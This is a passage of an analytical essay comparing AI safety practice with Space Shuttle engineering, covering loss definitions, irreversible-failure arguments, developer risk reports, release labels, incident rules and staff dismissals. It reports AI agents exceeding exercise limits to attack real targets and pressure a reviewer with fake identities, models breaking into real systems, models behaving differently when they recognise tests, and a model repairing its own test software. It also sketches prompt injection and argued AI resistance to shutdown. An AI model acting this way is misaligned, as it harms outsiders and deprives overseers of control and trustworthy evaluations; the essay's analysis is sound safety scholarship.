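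Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. That leaves up to 20 disagreements among 500 patients, though two doctors can disagree without either being wrong. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raised unresolved questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. Even so, the patients know they are using AI, each prescription leaves a record, and the drugs are fairly mild.

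In cars and robots, software can kill within seconds. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla's Autopilot driving system failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. Federal investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who, unlike Brown, had not chosen to use an automated system. Prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, although the system had also failed to recognize the woman. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

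Some newer robots take instructions from language models. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed these robots' safety rules by talking to them. A flaw that produces an offensive paragraph in a chat window could make a robot hit someone. The developer that released the model may not know that another company has put it in a robot.

Biological misuse takes more steps, because someone would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work after getting a model's advice. The victims would not have consented to the risk and might never have used AI. Investigators could identify the pathogen from samples, but the samples would not show that a chatbot had helped. To find that out, investigators would need the attacker's computer or the developer's records, and the developer would have no records if the attacker had used an open-weight model.

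Attackers are also using AI against the machines that run physical services. In August 2026, five US federal agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned about attacks on Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Attackers were using AI-written programs, disguised as monitoring tools, to look for poorly protected controllers and develop ways to exploit them. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water companies, stressed that the threat was active rather than theoretical. The agencies' warning described preparation but no physical damage.

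According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries.

### Safety engineering without physical damage

Safety engineers define a loss as anything the designers decide a system must not cause, so the Shuttle's lessons can extend beyond physical accidents. Kroll and colleagues use this definition to discuss Challenger alongside the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which hurt nobody physically. The bank's risk staff ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, then changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank failed.

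Kroll and colleagues recommend a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Applied to the Dutch benefits case, it would go roughly like this:

1. Define the loss: the government takes money from a family that was entitled to it.
2. Find the hazard, a condition that could lead to the loss in the worst circumstances: officials can demand repayment because of a risk score that nobody has checked.
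3. Map who controls what, and what they learn afterwards: officials can stop a family's payments but may never find out what happens to the family.
4. Remove the hazard: officials may not demand repayment until someone independent has examined the family's evidence.

The loss could happen even if every part of the system worked as designed, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss it.

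Software companies already use related methods for losses that are not physical. Engineers who keep a website running often set an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service exceeds that, managers can delay new features until it is more stable. Kroll and colleagues point out that this differs from safety engineering, which tries to avoid a defined loss altogether. They also think the budget works mainly because managers commit to it in advance.

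Kroll and colleagues use examples like these to reject the assumption that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" that needs a new science of safety. They note that complex machines have always surprised their makers. On one Shuttle mission, a crack turned one kind of electronic component into another, and control units interpreted the same sensors differently. Most of the failures they describe came from haste, bad incentives and managers who did not want bad news, and an AI company can have all of these problems too.

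Much of the best reply comes from Kroll and colleagues' own list of open questions. They do not know whether STAMP will work without changes for AI models, which learn their behavior from examples rather than from written requirements like those for aircraft software. The method also requires a team to list losses and describe how people will use the system. A team could do both in a few weeks for a benefits office. But people may ask a general chatbot to draft a will or diagnose a rash, and its developer can list only some of the ways such uses could go wrong.

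People also disagree about what counts as a loss. Everyone wanted the Shuttle to come back, but one voter may call a political argument manipulation while another calls it persuasion. Kroll and colleagues reasonably want the public to debate these definitions, but a developer may have to release a product before the public agrees.

Unlike a rubber seal, an AI model can also recognize that it is being tested. In OpenAI's experiments with simulated conversations, a model recognized nearly all conventional test conversations as tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, engineers cannot assume that a good result will hold in use.

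Kroll and colleagues are right that safety methods apply even when the harm is not physical, and their approach fits AI built for a narrow task, such as scoring benefit claims or prescribing acne cream. Their case is weaker for general-purpose models, which need new ways to test learned behavior. But developers can add these tests without discarding what engineers know about schedules, incentives and ignored warnings.

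### Does being physical make the difference?

Whether a harm is physical matters partly because physical harm is usually easier to see and trace, but there are exceptions. Cancers caused by asbestos can take decades to appear, and many workers did not know they were at risk. The Arup fraud injured no one, but the company could count exactly what it had lost. Even visible physical evidence does not guarantee that anyone will act, since NASA kept flying the shuttle after finding damaged O-rings.

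The Dutch scandal did far more damage than the Utah pilot, although the Dutch software produced only a score and the pilot puts drugs on people's skin. The pilot's patients volunteered, and a physician can check the record and stop a bad treatment. The Dutch families had not agreed to the scoring and could not see how it worked.

Visibility, traceability and consent therefore explain most of the difference, though they matter for different reasons. If nobody sees a harm, nobody looks for its cause. Without traceability, investigators who see a harm may still fix the wrong thing or blame the wrong person. Kroll and colleagues distinguish traceability from openness, because publishing thousands of pages does not help unless someone can use them to connect a result to a decision.

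Consent affects whether it is fair to impose a risk, not how safe the system is, and it requires people to know what they are accepting. The Shuttle's astronauts had agreed to fly but did not know about the O-ring problem. A chatbot user who clicks through the terms of service knows even less about the model's faults, and a stranger whose data an AI agent steals has not accepted any terms.

Physical harm still deserves some extra weight. When carelessness causes harm, courts generally compensate people more readily for injuries than for purely financial losses, so companies have more reason to prevent injuries. Money can also repair some losses but not a death. The Dutch government later offered families at least €30,000 each, which could pay off debts but not bring back the people who had killed themselves.

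## Can an AI failure still be sudden, large and irreversible?

After most of the AI failures described so far, someone could still respond, for example by restoring an older model or paying compensation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody could respond to the most serious failure. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare creating an AI more capable than humanity to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach if it breaks. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider losing control of such an AI the default outcome.

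### Spacecraft that nobody can reach

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), uses two Mars missions to develop the comparison. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix late faults. On November 11, 1982, they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers could not send a second update to repair the first.

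NASA lost contact with the other spacecraft, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested parts of the spacecraft on Earth, but no test there could fully reproduce those conditions.

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

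1. Resistance: a developer eventually builds a system that can stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
2. Weaker test subjects: until then, developers can test their safety methods only on systems without that ability, so they cannot be sure the methods will work on the first system that has it.
3. No second attempt: if the methods fail on that system, people lose control permanently and cannot use what they have learned to try again.

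The argument depends mainly on the premise that an AI system would resist correction. NASA also accepted untested conditions on every new kind of mission, but after a failure NASA had usually lost a spacecraft and could build another. If people can still correct an AI system, they can try again, so the lack of a second attempt mostly follows from resistance.

The system would also need a reason to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can give an AI goals that nobody chose, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the AI off. A Lawfare review of their book says they leave three questions open: how hard it is to make an AI do what its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. An optimistic answer to any of these would weaken the argument considerably.

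The space probe comparison also has limits. AI runs on computers on Earth, where staff can cut the power, and engineers have rescued spacecraft that nobody could visit. In November 2023 Voyager 1, more than 15 billion miles away, stopped sending readable data. Engineers traced the fault to a memory chip and moved the affected code elsewhere, and by April 2024 the probe was sending usable data again. They succeeded because Voyager 1 still accepted commands, which Viking 1 did not. An AI that worked against its operators could be harder to recover than either spacecraft because it could resist repair.

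Losing the ability to try again also reduces how much risk is tolerable. NASA could keep flying the Shuttle after it lost Challenger, but nobody could continue an AI program after an unrecoverable failure. If each new generation of AI had a 2 percent chance of such a failure, the chance of getting through 20 generations would be only about 67 percent.

### Would there be time to learn?

One reply is that AI abilities arrive in steps, so developers can learn from each model before building the next. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that organizations do not let a system make important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. An AI that badly misread its instructions would fail on the less important decisions first.

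A test of Claude Mythos 5 by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, offers some support for this. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, but the results were consistent with a roughly steady trend. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

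METR also found that its tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, which makes the trend it measured less reassuring. Even steady progress may be too fast for people to use what they learn. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has found that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and most governments take longer than that to pass a law.

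*Irretrievability* makes a similar point using the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army arrived battalion by battalion, so France could see the attack develop, but it had no time to rebuild its defenses in the right place. Many small chances to learn do not guarantee a second chance at the whole project, just as a shoe company can redesign a shoe several times and still go out of business permanently.

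Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliable performance is stronger for an AI that makes honest mistakes than for one that behaves well while people are checking but differently once it has more power. They treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and after release. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers usually solve such problems only after failing a few times.

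Another reply is that institutions can absorb failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and organizations will largely determine how fast it affects the world. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. One reason for doubt is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

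Kapoor and colleagues also describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks. Ordinary measures can provide resilience, such as offline backups at a hospital or manual controls at a water plant. These measures help against many kinds of failure, so nobody has to predict which model will cause trouble. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right that resilience is neglected, much of this protection does not exist yet. Defenses that do exist can also fail, as France's expensive ones did when Germany invaded in 1940.

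The simplest reply is that people can still switch off today's models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, and neither model resisted. This is a good reason to think the argument does not apply to current models, but it cannot settle whether the argument applies to future ones, because the first premise is about a more capable system.

### Evidence that would favor each side

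The disagreement is partly about things that researchers can observe before any catastrophe.

| Question | Would favor the one-attempt argument | Would favor its critics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do abilities arrive predictably? | A model gains a dangerous ability that tests of earlier models gave no sign of | Forecasts based on weaker models keep proving accurate |
| Do safety methods carry over? | Methods that worked on one generation fail on the next | The same methods keep working, even when models cannot tell that they are in a test |
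| Can people still intervene? | A model disables its monitoring or keeps a hidden copy of itself running | Staff repeatedly catch serious misconduct early and stop it |
| Do defenses hold? | One failure spreads through many organizations before anyone contains it | Organizations contain failures and recover quickly |

Researchers cannot yet answer all of these questions reliably. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

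If the critics are right, waiting through several more uneventful generations of AI will strengthen their case, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive evidence would be a disaster after which nobody could act on it. This possibility is a reason to take weaker warnings seriously, though not to treat every warning as proof.

### Why a clean record says little about the next model

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15. It rated the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

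In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

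The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A clean record is weak evidence about the next model. A model might cause no catastrophe because it has good aims, or because it has bad aims but is not capable enough to act on them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a weak model has bad aims, and that it would have a 95 percent chance of a clean record if its aims were bad and a 100 percent chance if they were good. After a clean record, the chance that its aims are bad falls only from 20 to about 19 percent. If the next model is similar but far more capable, that 19 percent chance is much more dangerous, because the model would be better able to act on bad aims.

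Challenger's last launch also went beyond past experience. The air temperature was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, so the earlier safe flights had not tested the boosters in such cold. For an AI model, the untested condition may be greater capability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misconduct from its monitoring. If that claim is right, finding no serious misconduct is evidence that little or none occurred. But a more capable model might be better at hiding it, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Another of Anthropic's safeguards had already failed unnoticed. The commentary on the report mentions an eleven-month gap in a filter connected with chemical and biological weapons.

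Capability limits justify confidence only while someone can measure them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data to examine the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were also saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

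### Harm before a model's release

Before liftoff, a Shuttle endangered the people working on it but not the public. In March 1981, nitrogen gas inside Columbia fatally injured two technicians after a launch rehearsal. An AI model can affect people outside the company before its release, because developers and evaluators run it on computers that may connect to the internet.

In July 2026, AI agents went beyond a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and targeted real people or organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some safeguards. AISI counted 19 actions against real targets across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities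 to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

AISI stated that its investigation "has not identified any resulting real-world harm". The actions began on July 25, and the institute's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28. They stopped every run within about an hour.

Critics of the one-attempt argument can reasonably cite this incident, because a careful reviewer blocked the code and staff shut the agents down easily. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated computers they ran on. But AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. It had also relied on general security monitoring, with nobody watching the exercise itself as it ran.

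The reasons for the agents' behavior are only partly clear. They were trying to complete the exercise, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe they couldn't do so within its limits. In other runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed and still went beyond those limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because this had not seemed necessary before. AISI also could not be sure when the agents understood that these people were real.

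AISI (2026) replayed the situation in a follow-up study. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their behavior in real use may not have improved as much. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

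There have been other such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside company. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

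In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI had a similar problem when an agent it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

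### When the developer is the main user

Developers also use models in their own work before releasing them, and some of these models are never released. On July 15, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A model used inside an AI company may be able to change the company's code, its safety research or the data for training later models. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use.

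METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt to assess this danger at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR looked at whether agents inside these companies might start running without permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

California law requires some disclosure of these risks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their most advanced models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

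SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before using a model internally, and the state does not set a level of risk above which that use is forbidden. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reaches the same capability with less computing falls outside it. Developers must report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The state might therefore never learn of a near miss like the one at AISI.

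The European Union's AI Act is weaker on internal use because it generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But companies that sign a voluntary code of practice are expected to assess serious risks throughout a model's development.

Much therefore depends on rules that developers set for themselves. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally and monitors that use. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticized the company for adopting a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility makes sense while methods for measuring the risk are so immature, but it leaves the decision to a company that wants to use the model.

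METR favors assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing individual models when they are publicly released. Regular assessments would catch changes in how a company uses its models between releases. They would also cover unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Model 2 in July.

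## Do AI developers relax scrutiny once a model is treated as ready?

Regular assessments of a whole company could show whether its staff check a model less carefully once people are using it. Few such assessments exist, so outsiders rely on release notes, safety documents and public disputes. These are better evidence of what developers disclose than of how hard they look for faults.

Once NASA considered the Shuttle operational, it checked less, required less reporting, planned for a flight rate it could not sustain, and took safe returns as proof of safety. AI developers have done something similar in each case, but the evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others.

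### What a release label changes

The president announced the Shuttle's one official label, whereas AI developers can redefine theirs at any time. Google (2026), for example, announced in July that it would rename a set of features for business customers from "Gemini Alpha" to "Gemini Beta". A beta product is usually closer to finished than an alpha, but the terms of service and the administrators' controls stayed the same.

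Other labels have practical effects. In spring 2025, the label on a Gemini model determined how much safety documentation Google published with it.

| Label | Conditions of use | Safety documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | Not for finished products; Google could swap the model without notice | None at release |
| Preview | Some limits on use | A model card, which summarizes how Google built and tested the model |
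| Generally available | Google supports its use in finished products | A detailed technical report, once per family of models |

Google told developers at the time that it released experimental models partly to gather feedback and partly to "highlight the pace of innovation". The "experimental" label was therefore also publicity, as Richard Truly thought the "operational" label had been at NASA.

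Google has since relaxed its rules for the middle label, "preview." In March 2025 its terms prohibited using preview models in finished products, but Google wrote in its 2026 documentation that a preview model "may be used for production." A company can now build a service for its customers on a model whose name still suggests it is unfinished.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, saying it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company published no model card. By March 28, Google (2025) had made the model available to every business customer with access to the Gemini app. The next day it began offering the model free to all Gemini users. "The team is sprinting," the company wrote in a post that Android Authority (2025) reproduced. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

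Google gave two explanations for the missing card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi described such releases as a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch, which is hard to reconcile with giving the model to every Gemini user.

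The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16, when Google relabeled the model as a preview. Its performance scores came from the experimental version released on March 25, so the card described a model that people had already been using for 22 days.

The card's safety section gave little detail. It stated that the rate of text violations of Google's content policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points compared with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it gave neither model's rate, so readers could not tell whether violations had fallen from 4 percent to 0.4 percent or from 40 percent to 36.4 percent. The card also listed tests for dangerous capabilities without giving their results. Google published the results on April 28, 34 days after the release, in a 17-page document. According to TIME, the document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas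 such as hacking.

Critics pointed out that Google had told the White House in July 2023 that it would publish safety reports on major new models, and had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory", because without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested the card was sparse either because Google had not finished its tests or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch.

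In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the letter asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AISI. But it told TIME it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after March 25, so AISI's tests could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

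Google arguably kept its Seoul commitment to report publicly on a model's capabilities, even though its report was late, because the commitment set no deadline. Its defense is weaker on another Seoul commitment, to explain how governments and other outsiders help assess a model's risks. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about this in April, and it named its outside testers only when TIME asked in August.

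### The Shuttle case in reverse

At both NASA and Google, the duty to share information depended on a label, so opposite labels had a similar effect. NASA gave the Shuttle an ambitious label, though it carried only a few people several times a year, and a safety official cited that label when removing a reporting rule. Google cited a modest label when postponing a safety document for a model that it offered to hundreds of millions of people.

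At NASA, senior managers went without the information, whereas at Google, according to its card, an internal safety council reviewed test results and made the release decisions. Google's delay in publishing is well documented. It may also have tested less, but that is an inference that nothing it has published confirms or rules out.

Other developers have used labels in similar ways. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, came 22 days late.

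California has since made this kind of delay harder. Under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The law exempts access provided mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company might argue that an experimental release is exempt, but would struggle to defend that claim for a free app with hundreds of millions of users.

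### Limited previews in 2026

In 2026 developers began to restrict some models because they were so capable. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model on October 28. The model went first to a group of cybersecurity defenders while Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, Google runs background checks on each defender organization. The organization may give the model only to its own security staff and must track how they use it.

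Anthropic had made a similar division in June between Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for selected partners.

These restrictions are evidence against a general decline in scrutiny. Unlike the experimental label on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they kept the number of users small, and outsiders could examine the most dangerous abilities before most people had access.

But the restricted period can be short. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reports that the model opened to businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, which was 13 days after the first announcement. In that time, skilled defenders could find obvious weaknesses but had little chance of finding rare ones. They were also unlikely to ask for advice about a divorce, so their experience revealed little about how the model would treat people who did.

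### Who has to hear about an incident

In 1983 NASA reduced what its project offices had to report. AI developers, by contrast, started with almost no legal reporting duties and now have several.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
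2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

The developer usually has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

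The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

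Most of these rules apply only after actual harm, so they would not have covered O-ring erosion, which hurt nobody before Challenger. California's fourth category is the main exception, because a model's deception can be reportable before it harms anyone. The deadlines also do little to speed up discovery. For example, one of the intrusions Anthropic found in August 2026 had happened in January.

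It is less clear what happens inside companies. No memo has become public in which an AI developer narrows its internal reporting because it has released a model. This is only weak evidence that developers don't do this, since the Raines memo became public only because an accident had led to an inquiry.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Formal rules are only one way managers learn of problems. The night before Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, objected to flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. An organization can learn later from objections it ignored, so it loses information if its staff stop raising them.

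On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

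The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. OpenAI has good reason to protect sensitive information, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators, who depend on that information, as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

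SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR about a problem may have less protection than one who tells the government.

Kroll and colleagues recommend rewarding "curmudgeons", employees who persistently look for what could go wrong. The objections OpenAI's staff raise over the next year would be better evidence of whether the company still rewards such employees than either side's account of the firings.

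### Sixteen days between models

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Those releases averaged at most about 16 days apart. Earlier in the year, Google had also released four versions of Gemini Flash, a smaller model, in 106 days, the last of them three weeks after the third (Shao, 2026).

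The essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* asserts that outside evaluators typically get days to examine a model before release. It cites a European recommendation of at least 20 business days and proposes 60. If Google kept releasing a model every 16 days, it would release about five models in 60 business days. Even a 20-business-day evaluation would not finish before the next model came out, although several teams could work in parallel and some new models differ little from earlier ones.

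Time pressure can also weaken the separation between a test and the model being tested. The essay cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which disclosed that staff short of time had used the model to fix the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own evaluation in this way. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 did so.

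At this pace, only some findings from one release can shape the next. A flaw that users report quickly could lead to a better filter on the next model, but changing that model's weights is harder. Google announced Carbon two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, and had probably finished most of Carbon's training by the time the public began using Argon. If a fault took six months to cause visible harm, Google would release about 11 more models in the meantime.

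NASA had the same difficulty when it reviewed Challenger's readiness before the preceding mission had landed. But NASA was trying to meet a schedule it had promised Congress and its customers, while AI companies set most of their own dates and sometimes miss them. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its planned June launch and would come out "as soon as it’s ready". OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's delay may have had more to do with performance than safety, but both cases show that a developer can hold back an important model.

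Competition may still weaken the rules developers set for themselves. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025 to let it consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The revision also removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks OpenAI assesses before release. This is one of the clearest documented reductions in scrutiny, but OpenAI applied it to future models and did not justify it by pointing to a finished one.

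### Are AI companies normalizing deviance?

In a December 2025 essay that Willison quotes and endorses, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies had begun to trust the output of language models even though the models remain unreliable. He describes companies that let models take actions with real consequences, see nothing go wrong most of the time, and then relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

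Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant asked to summarize an email might obey a command hidden in it to forward the user's files.

A clean record is poor evidence of safety against such attacks. Suppose a company's agent reads 10,000 emails, one in 10,000 emails contains an attack, and the agent obeys one attack in five. The chance that no attack succeeds is about 82 percent. If criminals then notice the agent and put attacks in one email out of 100, the company can expect about 20 successful attacks in the next 10,000 emails, although the agent has not changed. The Shuttle's O-rings were exposed to hot gas on every flight, but an agent may go months without encountering an attacker.

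Vaughan's concept requires more than misplaced confidence. In her account of the O-rings, the process had four steps:

1. Engineers had a standard, which was that hot gas should not damage the seals.
2. They found damage that departed from it.
3. They reviewed the damage under NASA's procedures and judged it acceptable.
4. The accepted damage became the new standard, against which they judged the next case.

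Vaughan stressed that the engineers were mostly following the rules. Willison's summary describes organizations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols", which is closer to misconduct.

Rehberger's argument fits the last two steps well, because each success makes the next risk look more acceptable. It fits the first step less well, because many companies never had a standard for how reliable a model must be before it can act alone, so they could not have drifted from one. They may instead be taking a risk they have not measured. That is also dangerous, but these companies need to write a standard rather than return to an old one.

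The concept applies more directly where a company began with a rule. The Apollo essay gives the example of Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, and by April 2026, according to the essay, the fourth was still undefined. Anthropic had revised its policy in the meantime, so it may have complied with the rules in force at each point. That fits Vaughan's account, in which the rules shift. But a company can have good reasons to rewrite a rule, and a single change does not establish a pattern.

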